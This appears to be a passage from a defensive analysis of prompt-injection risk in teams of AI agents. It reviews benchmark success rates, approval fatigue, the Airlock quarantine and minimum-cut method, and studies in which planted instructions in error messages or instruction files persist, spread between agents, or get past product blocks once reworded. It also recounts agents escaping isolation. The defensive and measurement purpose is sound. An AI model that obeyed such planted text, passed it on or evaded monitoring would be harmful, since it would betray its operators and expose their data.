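Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.7, the corresponding figures on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark were about 0.1 per cent and 5 to 6 per cent.

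By July 2026, Anthropic had retired that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. On the replacement, which uses more varied and realistic tasks, an attacker with 15 attempts at a task succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5. The rate was 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the most resistant rival, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

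Anthropic also adds two safeguards outside the main model. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. A setting called auto mode combines the two, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 web-browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

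Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a wider range of results.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Measure | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Success on one attempt | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Known attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Controlling a computer screen, adaptive attacker | Share of attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
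| Web browsing, attacks written by professionals | Share of attempts | 2.64% | 0% |
| Programming, adaptive attacker | Share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Programming, stronger adaptive attacker | Share of attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The browsing test used auto mode as its safeguard, and the other tests used only probes. None of the 1,100 attempts in the browsing test succeeded, but if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 0.3 per cent could still have produced that result.

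The adaptive attackers in the programming tests were versions of Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks. Gray Swan trained both versions on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and gave them 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this far more generous to attackers than real conditions, because outsiders rarely know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a good reason not to treat 57 per cent as a forecast, but the results also show how quickly a low figure can become outdated. Shade succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 in July, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93 per cent in September. The September tests also sent some of Opus 5's requests to an older model, but the earlier Shade succeeded in only 2.68 per cent of attempts under those conditions, so most of the increase came from the better attacker.

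Fable 5.1 also depends on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable's safety filters flag because they might involve hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a successful attack, but its filters had let these requests through, so they may have contained weaker attacks. A firm choosing a model for its resistance to attack should ask which other models may answer in its place.

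The kind of work most exposed to attack also varies between models. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained programming environment, but had a 78.6 per cent chance of succeeding within 200 attempts when the model controlled a screen without safeguards. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks best when controlling a screen and worst when programming. The attackers differed, so the two models' results are not directly comparable, but a good score for one kind of agent is weak evidence about another. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

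### What 0.1 per cent means over 100,000 exposures

Suppose a firm's agents read 100,000 injected messages, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successes is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It reaches 50 per cent after 693 exposures and 95 per cent after about 3,000. By 100,000, a success is practically certain.

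Persistent attackers would produce a similar total. Opus 4.7's 5 to 6 per cent rate implies that if 1,000 attackers each made 100 adaptive attempts against it, 50 to 60 would succeed at least once.

An exposure here means that the agent reads an injected message. If one in a thousand emails contains an injection, 100,000 emails produce 100 exposures, and the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent. A small firm that attracts few attacks could reasonably accept that risk for an agent with modest permissions. A company with millions of customers could not count on so few attacks, and an attacker can send the same email to all of those customers.

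The harm from 100 successful attacks depends on which agents they hijack. Hijacking Researcher 100 times gives the firm some misleading notes, but hijacking an agent that can read every record and send email anywhere may expose all the firm's suppliers the first time it happens. The case for giving resistant agents broader access is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is tolerable or easy to reverse.

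### Approval by people and by software

Supervision is supposed to catch what the model misses. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, which doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. But within weeks Anthropic noticed that users paid less attention as the requests accumulated (approval fatigue).

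The person who approves Ledger's payments faces the same problem. A draft with a false account number looks much like the hundreds of correct drafts before it, unless the screen also shows the number in the supplier's record.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This lets the agent keep working, but the user has to notice when it goes off course. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands, and doubts that this kind of supervision will work well for teams of agents.

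Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked, and blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. At that rate, 100,000 harmless commands would lead to about 400 unnecessary interruptions. The 83 per cent figure does not measure injected actions, but if the classifier caught them at the same rate, about 17 of the 100 successes calculated above would still get through. The browsing tests suggest that the full set of safeguards can do much better against injections.

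Some attacks are hard for a supervisor to notice. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt came from the user and worked in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. When staff later shared the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the company added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

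Anthropic concludes that developers should limit the environment first and shape the model's behaviour second. It describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Firm limits can also lighten supervision. After Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, permission requests fell by 84 per cent because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox already kept within bounds.

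### Tracing a fault through a team

When a fault gets past the model and its supervisors, a later event may still reveal it, such as a supplier reporting a wrong account number or a worker asking for a tool it isn't allowed to use. By then, other agents may have read the bad output. Stopping only the faulty worker would leave those agents running, and stopping the whole team would throw away good work.

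*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop only the affected work. The system, Airlock, runs on top of EdgeCitadel, software that manages a team of agents across several machines. A supervising program on each machine handles, checks and logs every task, message and outside action, and the agents never hold the credentials for devices or the messaging system.

Permissions narrow as work moves down the team, much as in Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain. When a parent task p delegates to a child task c, EdgeCitadel limits the child's scope to what the parent's scope and the administrator's policy for that agent both allow:

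Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p).

Grant stands for the administrator's policy. Each task also has a time limit and a quota, and the supervising program ends any task that exceeds them.

These limits do not show which agents have influenced others. For example, Ledger gets its authority from the orchestrator but its account numbers from Reader. Airlock therefore keeps a provenance record, a log of which agent read which output. The system can add entries but never change them. The record also links successive turns of a conversation that share memory, so an agent that read something false remains under suspicion in later turns. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used everything it received.

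When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the record forward to find everything the fault has reached, which Zhan and colleagues call tainted. With X₀ as the set of original faults, their rule is

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or there is a link u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

An agent or output is tainted if it is an original fault, or if it used something from a source after that source became tainted. If Reader hands Ledger a form in the morning and opens a hostile invoice in the afternoon, the form does not taint Ledger. When an alert shows only a symptom, such as a wrong payment, Airlock first traces backwards to a short list of possible causes.

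### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses every tainted agent, revokes its ability to send anything out, and holds its outputs and pending actions. This needs no complicated calculation, but it stops any harmless work those agents were doing.

The other response, the minimum cut, is meant to keep the fault from reaching any action the operator has chosen to protect. Airlock builds a graph with the tainted agents at one end and the protected actions at the other, linked by the messages, tasks and commands that could carry the fault forward. Its switches remove links, for example by pausing an agent or revoking one permission. A cut is a set of switches that leaves no route from the tainted agents to the protected actions, and the minimum cut is the set with the lowest total cost.

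Suppose an alert flags Reader's form after its contents have reached Ledger and Mailer. The firm wants to protect two actions, creating payment drafts and sending email. It might face these choices, with made-up costs for the work lost:

| Switch | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause Ledger | All of Ledger's work | 5 |
| Revoke Ledger's drafting permission | New payment drafts | 2 |
| Pause Mailer | All of Mailer's work | 4 |
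| Revoke Mailer's sending permission | Outgoing email | 3 |

Every route from the form to a protected action passes through one of the two permissions. Revoking both costs 5, while pausing both agents costs 9, so Airlock would revoke the permissions. Ledger could still look up supplier records for the staff.

A switch is useful only if it takes effect in time. Let R(a) be the links that switch a removes. Airlock counts only the links it expects to remove before they can carry an action:

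R̂(a) = { e ∈ R(a) : t_now + β + L(σ(a)) < d(e) }

Here d(e) is the earliest time link e could be used, L(σ(a)) is the expected time for an order to reach the switch's machine, and β is the time allowed for planning. By default L is 400 milliseconds and β is 50 milliseconds, so a switch counts as stopping only actions that are more than 450 milliseconds away. If Mailer were due to send an email in 300 milliseconds, revoking its permission would not count as stopping that email.

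Airlock then chooses the set of switches C that solves

min Σ c(a) over a ∈ C, subject to s ↛ t in G \ ⋃ R̂(a).

G is the graph, s stands for the tainted agents, t stands for the protected actions, and c(a) is a rough estimate of the healthy work that switch a would stop. The condition requires that no path lead from s to t once the chosen switches have removed their links. A bad estimate of c(a) can waste work, but it doesn't weaken this condition.

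Finding the best cut is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a standard network-flow algorithm finds it in a single pass when the switches on each agent are nested, meaning that each stronger switch stops everything a weaker one would. For example, pausing an agent stops everything that blocking its outgoing actions would stop, and blocking those actions stops everything that revoking one permission would. A credential shared by several agents can break the nesting, because revoking it affects all of them at once. Airlock then has to use slower methods, which adds a practical reason to give every worker its own credentials.

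The agents keep working while Airlock calculates, so the graph can change before the switches take effect. Airlock therefore first imposes the cut together with temporary restrictions on anything the fault might still reach. It waits until every machine has confirmed its orders and the central log has caught up, then lifts the restrictions it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted action can reach a protected target after that confirmation. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds in their main tests, and the guarantee doesn't cover actions completed before it.

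### The smart-home test

Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a schedule for the devices. An assistant answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. An automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers put a false entry in the schedule, then triggered an alert either early, before the assistant had read the schedule, or late, 15 seconds after it had begun serving users.

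By the time of the late alert, 15 of the service's 81 tasks were already tainted and seven wrong lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 wrong commands were still preventable, and the first of those came 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table shows what happened after the alert under each response, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the false schedule | Commands from the unrelated automation |
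|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the faulty output came too late because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the automation, which had nothing wrong with it. Both versions of Airlock stopped every wrong lamp command and left the automation running.

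In this test, though, full quarantine did no better than stopping the planner's team, because the automation agent was not part of that team. The minimum cut kept the assistant available, but almost all of its answers came from the false schedule. Zhan and colleagues had chosen to protect the lamp but not the answers. A firm that uses a minimum cut must likewise choose what to protect, and an answer that seems harmless may lead an employee to do something the software would have blocked.

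Airlock's advantage over stopping a team was clearer in more complicated jobs, in which agents on three sites exchanged results. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all further harm in only 15 of 54 runs, because agents outside the team had already read the bad output. Both versions of Airlock prevented all further harm in all 54 runs.

### Tests with language models and existing controls

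The agents in those tests followed fixed programs. Zhan and colleagues also built a physical smart-home system run mostly by language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. Its agents prepared three meeting rooms from a shared calendar. When the researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it accepted it in every run.

This case limits the argument from model resistance. The booking was false information, not a hidden command, so a model that had learned to ignore planted commands would have had no reason to reject it. The same applies to a false account number on an invoice.

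Without containment, Gemma 4 and the three commercial models produced 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements in 20 runs after the alert. With Airlock, no model produced any. When the fault began with the main planner, full quarantine silenced the assistant. Under the minimum cut, it answered five of six questions correctly, and the sixth was about the room with the corrupted booking. The minimum cut is more attractive here than in the first test because most of the assistant's information was still good.

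Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls in two existing agent frameworks. Google's A2A can cancel one agent or all of them. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling all the agents prevented it in every run but saved none of the healthy work that was at risk. LangGraph can return a job to an earlier checkpoint and run it again. This also stopped the fault, but it saved only 16 per cent of the work from being redone and repeated 25 outside actions. An invoice team, for example, could send a supplier the same notice twice.

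Airlock prevented further harm in all 42 runs. Full quarantine kept a median of 83 per cent of the healthy work at risk, and the minimum cut kept 100 per cent, but the difference between matched runs was too small to be conclusive. The cut clearly did better when a misbehaving agent kept creating new tasks and the fault spread very quickly, keeping all the healthy work compared with 54 per cent under quarantine. For most jobs, the simpler quarantine looks like a sensible default.

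### What quarantine depends on

Quarantine depends on an alert that identifies the right source. In the main comparisons, the researchers triggered the alert themselves and told Airlock which output was faulty. In a separate test, EdgeCitadel's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults were agents exceeding their authority or time limits. Ledger could draft a payment to a false account without exceeding either limit. The firm would still need to check the account number against the supplier's record, and that check could simply block the draft.

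Someone also has to act on the alert. Zhan and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared package server. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent, and the run continued.

All traffic must pass through software that logs and controls it. If Reader and Ledger also shared a folder that EdgeCitadel did not manage, the provenance record would miss whatever passed through that folder. Airlock also needs narrow permissions, credentials kept away from agents and a controlled gateway for outside actions. These are the main parts of a sealed team, so Airlock is not simply an alternative to confinement. It allows the firm to set looser everyday limits because the firm can tighten them quickly.

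Zhan and colleagues also assume that the agents do not adapt to evade Airlock. This is reasonable for stale data or a malfunctioning tool, but it is a stronger assumption for prompt injection, because the person who wrote the instructions may be trying to avoid discovery. Their results support quarantine as a response to accidents and unsophisticated injections, but its value against a determined attacker remains untested.

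The prototype's central log also begins to fall behind with more than about ten agents on three machines. In a test with 63 agents spread over up to 63 simulated sites, the delay reached 52 to 91 seconds at the largest size, and Airlock prevented all further harm in only 1 of 22 runs. It did detect the problem, and it never reported a fault as contained when it wasn't. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the log among several coordinators.

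Quarantine cannot undo what has already happened. Airlock doesn't repair an agent's memory, which is why the assistant in the first smart-home test gave no correct answers after the late alert. It also can't recall a sent email. In the invoice team, a payment draft may wait hours for a person's approval, so even a slow alert could stop the payment. But an injected Mailer can send out bank details in less than a second, so quarantine may come too late to prevent the leak.

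## How much damage one injected worker can still do

The four approaches rest partly on different guesses about how much an attacker gains by hijacking one worker. If the attacker gains very little, a firm can accept lighter limits, but if one worker can steer the whole team, even a fast quarantine may come too late. The damage depends on what the worker can do with its own permissions and what it can get other agents to do with theirs.

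### Counting permissions on the invoice team

The invoice firm's four workers have two permissions each, or eight in total. Suppose an emailed invoice hijacks Reader. The number of permissions the attacker can then use depends on how the firm built the team:

| Design | Reader's direct reach | Reached through other agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers share credentials | 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
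| Sealed workers, and no agent uses Reader's form | 2 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| Sealed workers, and a typed form supplies values for payment drafts | 2 | 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Sealed workers, and the orchestrator relays free text to all of them | 2 | Up to 6 | Up to 8 of 8 |

With shared credentials, an injected Reader can search the supplier records and send email itself. If the workers are sealed, it can only read invoices and fill in its form. But the figure of 2 of 8 assumes no other agent uses the form, so an employee would have to check each invoice and prepare the payment by hand.

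Once Ledger uses the form, the attacker can influence a third permission, drafting payments. A typed form lets the attacker choose the amount, but it has no field for asking Ledger to look up another supplier's records. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes this kind of hand-off, in which the agent that reads untrusted content may pass on only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers, and never free text.

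If the orchestrator relays free text, each worker still has only its own credentials, but the attacker can ask every worker to use them. The OMNI-LEAK experiments measured data leaking through an orchestrator this way. The total is "up to" 8 because any worker may ignore the request. Free-text hand-offs are common, at least in research designs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found them in 10 of 15 academic schemes for teams of trading agents.

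### Direct reach and influence

An attacker who controls Reader can use Reader's own permissions at will. The attacker's influence over other agents is less certain, because another model has to act on what Reader wrote. That influence may also be narrower. For example, the attacker can change a draft through the typed form but can't choose when Ledger starts one.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that a review of an agent's permissions should also include the permissions of every agent it can influence. To find these, Parisel maps which agents can influence which others. The map links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, but only if the permissions involved are far enough apart in the organisation to matter. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because an agent that only receives tasks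 can still influence the sender through its results.

This method produces a higher count than the table. Suppose ordinary software carries the form from Reader to Ledger, and the firm sets Parisel's threshold low enough to include every link. Reader's count then includes both of Ledger's permissions. It also includes both of Mailer's, because Mailer reads drafts that Ledger wrote. The total is 6 of 8, compared with 3 of 8 when the count includes only what the form's fields can change. Parisel intends the higher figure as a warning about possible exposure and does not claim that an attacker could use all six permissions. The higher figure helps the firm find links to inspect, while the lower one is a better estimate of the exposure that remains after the firm has restricted those links.

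Either count can be too low if the firm lists only the tools it meant to provide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also includes credentials, network routes and any service that will act on the agent's behalf in the count. If Reader's mailbox password also opens the supplier database, Reader has at least three permissions, regardless of its instructions.

The permissions are also not equally dangerous. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service a weight and adds up the weights of everything an attacker could reach. For the invoice team, the firm might choose these weights:

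- 5 for sending email;
- 4 each for reading supplier records and drafting payments;
- 3 for reading approved drafts;
- 2 for reading invoices;
- 1 each for filling in the form, fetching web pages and writing notes.

Potential damage totals 21, of which a sealed Reader accounts for 3. Influence over payment drafts more than doubles Reader's share to 7, although its permission count rises only from 2 to 3. The paper also multiplies each agent's potential damage by the chance that somebody compromises it, so the workers most exposed to attack, Reader and Researcher on the invoice team, should control the least.

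### What remains inside a sealed compartment

Even a worker that can't reach beyond its own compartment can do five kinds of harm:

- **False output.** Reader enters the wrong amount in its form.
- **Corrupted or deleted local data.** Researcher overwrites its notes on a supplier.
- **Misuse of permitted actions.** Mailer sends one supplier's bank details to another.
- **Wasted money and compute.** Researcher fetches the same pages hundreds of times, and the firm pays for every model call.
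- **Planted text that persists.** Researcher saves an instruction in its notes and reads it again on the next job.

False output can waste hours of work even without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a public experiment in which four agents were organising an event. One of them invented a 93-person contact list. Another looked for it and created an empty file with a suitable name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours of work. The error spread even though the agents used different models from several companies.

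In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that had to work with a service an attacker controlled. Their attacks included both deletion and waste. One attack got the agent to delete a record of its own actions in all 300 trials. Losing such a record could hamper an investigation, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't change them. In a disposable sandbox, the firm can restore most other files from a clean copy.

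Another attack kept the agent repeating a useless repair. Ordinary jobs averaged 6,000 tokens, while successful attacks used 12 million. The attacker had asked for 100 attempts, and the test software didn't limit the number of steps. A cap on steps or spending would have stopped the loop early, even if no one had recognised it as an attack.

Misuse of permitted actions is harder to limit, because the worker needs them to do its job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent with a fixed plan to read a calendar and email John. Text planted in the calendar can still change the contents of the email. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain let through 4.0 per cent of destructive attacks and 12.1 per cent of manipulative ones, and most of these also misused permitted actions.

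*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long planted text lasts in OpenClaw, which loads a set of instruction files whenever an agent starts. Once an attack had altered one of those files, the change was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. The agents acted on the planted text again after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on how it had arrived.

Restricting which commands the agents could run stopped the harmful ones, but the planted text stayed in the file and the agents still passed it on. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the whole attack because it discarded the altered file at the end of the session. Zhang and colleagues found the settings of 14 active deployments online, and none had the sandbox turned on.

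### One malicious service and ten coding agents

CARI also shows how many agents a single compromised component can affect. In the main tests, an attacker controlled the server behind a small to-do application and planted instructions in its error messages. A coding agent working for another developer had to repair a failing test that used the server. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials with five models.

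Fu and colleagues then connected ten independent agents to one malicious server and repeated the test 15 times with each of three models.

| Model | Average number compromised, out of 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.47 | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.80 | 98.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 9.87 | 98.7% |

Each of the ten agents faced a different attack. Some were fairly mild, such as collecting a network address, while others sent a dummy login key to an outside server. The percentages therefore measure how many agents did something their developers hadn't authorised, not how much harm followed. The agents all trusted the same server and did not infect one another, so sealing them off from each other would have made no difference as long as each still had to use that server.

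How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how the planted text reaches the agent. Fu and colleagues gave agents identical text in a document, in a log, or in an error message that answered the agent's own request. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time in documents, 35.6 per cent in logs and 93.3 per cent in error messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 per cent. An agent has to take error messages seriously to repair anything, so Ledger might ignore an odd sentence in an invoice but act on the same sentence in an error from the supplier database.

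Attacks succeeded less often against commercial products than against the basic research software used in the main tests. The success rate was 61.3 per cent in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7 per cent in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several attacks that the products had blocked worked again when Fu and colleagues described the same action in less suspicious words. Both products ran with settings that let the agent act without a person's approval.

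These rates probably overstate the risk for a firm that uses the strongest current models. The models in CARI are older or smaller, and every test used the same simple application. Fu and colleagues expect larger projects to have the same weakness but do not claim the rates will be the same. The tests do show that counting Reader's permissions can miss the worst case. If an injected worker can change what a shared service returns, the potential damage includes everything that service's users can do.

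### Attacks on a six-agent financial pipeline

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared routes of attack within a team of six agents that analysed company filings. An orchestrator assigned the work, and five specialists retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

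| Defence | Through user input | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on messages entering and leaving agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Separate tool permissions for each role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
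| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Separate permissions stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role but had no effect on attacks that passed from one agent to another. This fits the distinction between direct reach and influence, since taking permissions away from Reader does not stop Ledger from treating what Reader writes as true.

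The success of signed messages is harder to explain, because an injected Reader can sign its own false messages. The record of each message's origin may have helped. It is also odd that the filters had no effect between agents, since Paul and Nandy placed them at every agent's boundary. The combined result is more convincing than the individual ones, although the paper's headline figure of 4.2 per cent does not match its table. The table's average, weighted by the number of attacks in each group, is 3.2 per cent, down from 31.2 per cent with instructions alone.

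All three models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024, and the table shows the result for whichever model did worst on each kind of attack. Current models would probably resist the same attacks better. But Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who could adapt to the defences might do better.

The 31 per cent figure allows a rough estimate of how many of the "up to 8 of 8" permissions an attacker would gain. If Reader's text reaches the other three workers and each independently obeys it 31 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67 per cent. On average, one attempt gives the attacker the use of Reader's two permissions plus 31 per cent of the other workers' six, or 2 + 6 × 0.31 = 3.9. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, the average is 2.1.

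### When compromised agents recruit others

An injected agent does more damage if the agents it influences pass the instructions on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides this risk into how often a first agent goes wrong, whether its output can reach another agent, and whether the other agent adopts it. The paper measures adoption with 20 test scenarios and four models. The models took a harmful action 0 to 5 per cent of the time on normal tasks, but 40 to 95 per cent of the time when they inherited another agent's unsafe work and had to continue it.

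A model that rarely starts harmful work may therefore readily continue it. But Wu and colleagues inserted the unsafe work directly into each agent's history, which is probably more persuasive than a message from another agent. They did not observe an outbreak that spread by itself.

Zhang and colleagues did observe spread from agent to agent, on a private test network. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text survived a restart, caused a harmful action and went out to another agent. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. When each agent had to rewrite the text before passing it on, the text spread through three agents on average, because the wording became vaguer along the way. Text passed on in a file stayed unchanged and reached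 an average of nearly five agents, where the test allowed at most five.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how such an attack might spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per round and that half of the infected agents are cleaned up each round. The projected infection settled at between 37 and 58 per cent of the population, depending on the model. With only one contact per agent and the same rate of clean-up, it died out. The number of contacts, which nobody measured, therefore matters as much as the measured success rate.

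Planted instructions don't automatically spread from one agent to others. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to get an agent to broadcast planted instructions to others on a simulated social network. The agent refused more than 14 variations, including fake system messages and instructions hidden in images.

An agent's position in the team also affects its influence. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that exchange messages until they settle on an answer. A single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over the outcome, and an agent's influence on the others depended largely on the layout of the network. The hostile agents used persuasion, not prompt injection, but an injected orchestrator, which exchanges messages with every worker, would probably have more influence than an injected Reader.

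Having fewer channels between agents isn't always safer. *MESA* (2026) corrupted one channel at a time. In a customer-service task, attacks succeeded about 35 per cent of the time when agents worked in a chain and 10 per cent when most could communicate with one another. Each customer-service agent held different facts, so in a chain no agent could contradict the corrupted message. In a debate task, where all the agents had the same question, the success rate reached only 7 per cent.

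A sealed team resembles the customer-service chain because sealing deliberately splits the facts between agents. The invoice firm can compensate by giving Ledger an independent source for anything important. The supplier's record is enough to check account numbers, but Ledger would also need the purchase order to check amounts. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,356 tests on six multi-agent systems and also concluded that a team's robustness depends on the agents' roles and the rules for their interactions as well as its layout.

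### A growth factor of 1.092

Whether compromise keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each compromised agent recruits before somebody removes it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an example with two groups. Networked agents can write to shared files or send messages. Isolated agents are more restricted but still use some of what the networked agents produce. The table shows how many new compromises one agent causes on average:

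| Source of the compromise | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group, an agent recruits fewer than one replacement, so neither group could sustain the spread alone. But networked agents also compromise isolated ones, which in turn compromise networked ones. Writing a and b for the top row and c and d for the bottom row, the long-run growth factor per generation is

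½ [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] = ½ (1.20 + √0.97) ≈ 1.092.

Because this value is above 1, the compromise is expected to grow. Starting from one networked agent, the expected sizes of the next three generations are 1.15, 1.26 and 1.38.

Now suppose the firm blocks the return path, so that isolated agents can no longer compromise networked ones. The 0.55 becomes 0, and the growth factor falls to 0.75. The next three generations are 1.15, 1.04 and 0.86, and the compromise eventually dies out. The firm doesn't even have to block the path completely. When a and d are both below 1, the two groups sustain the spread only if

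bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

Here the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. With b at 0.40, the spread stops growing once c falls below about 0.34, so cutting the return path by two-fifths would be enough.

A growth factor below 1 can still allow considerable damage. With the return path blocked, one compromised networked agent leads to about seven compromised agents in total, including itself, before the spread ends. In Matsuoka's example of a well-controlled system, which lowers all four numbers, the growth factor is 0.381 and the total is about 1.7. A firm should therefore check the expected total as well as whether the growth factor is below 1.

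Matsuoka chose all of these inputs to illustrate the method and says they are not estimates from real systems. The method also covers only agents that compromise one another, so it leaves out a malicious shared server like the one in CARI, which can directly reach ten agents at once.

### What to measure in real deployments

To replace these assumptions with facts, companies would have to measure teams of agents in actual use. They would need to know how often each kind of worker reads planted instructions and how often it follows them. For each channel between agents, they would need to know what share of recipients act on an injected worker's output. They would also have to record which permissions the attacker used, directly or through other agents, and how long it took to remove the compromised agent.

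A company could collect most of this safely by planting harmless instructions in its own workflows, such as a request to add a particular code word to a form. If it assigned similar jobs at random to sealed and unsealed teams, it could compare how far the code word spread in each. It could get the rates of spread from its logs. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an infection model to logs of test attacks and reproduced the overall pattern fairly closely, though its simulated networks had only five agents.

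The tests would have to be large, because 20 scenarios are too few to measure how often a rare failure starts, as Wu and colleagues point out. Records of real incidents are of limited help because they usually omit the agents that read a bad message and ignored it. After the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Nobody can calculate an adoption rate from those figures without knowing how many agents saw the plan and declined.

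The results could support different approaches for different firms. If injected workers in sealed teams rarely affected anything beyond their own permissions, the case for compartments would be much stronger. If most of the remaining damage came from false values in approved forms, a firm would gain more from checking the data than from tightening the compartments. If the code word rarely spread beyond the first agent even in unsealed teams, lighter limits with quarantine might be enough for work where mistakes can be reversed.

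## How compartments become connected in practice

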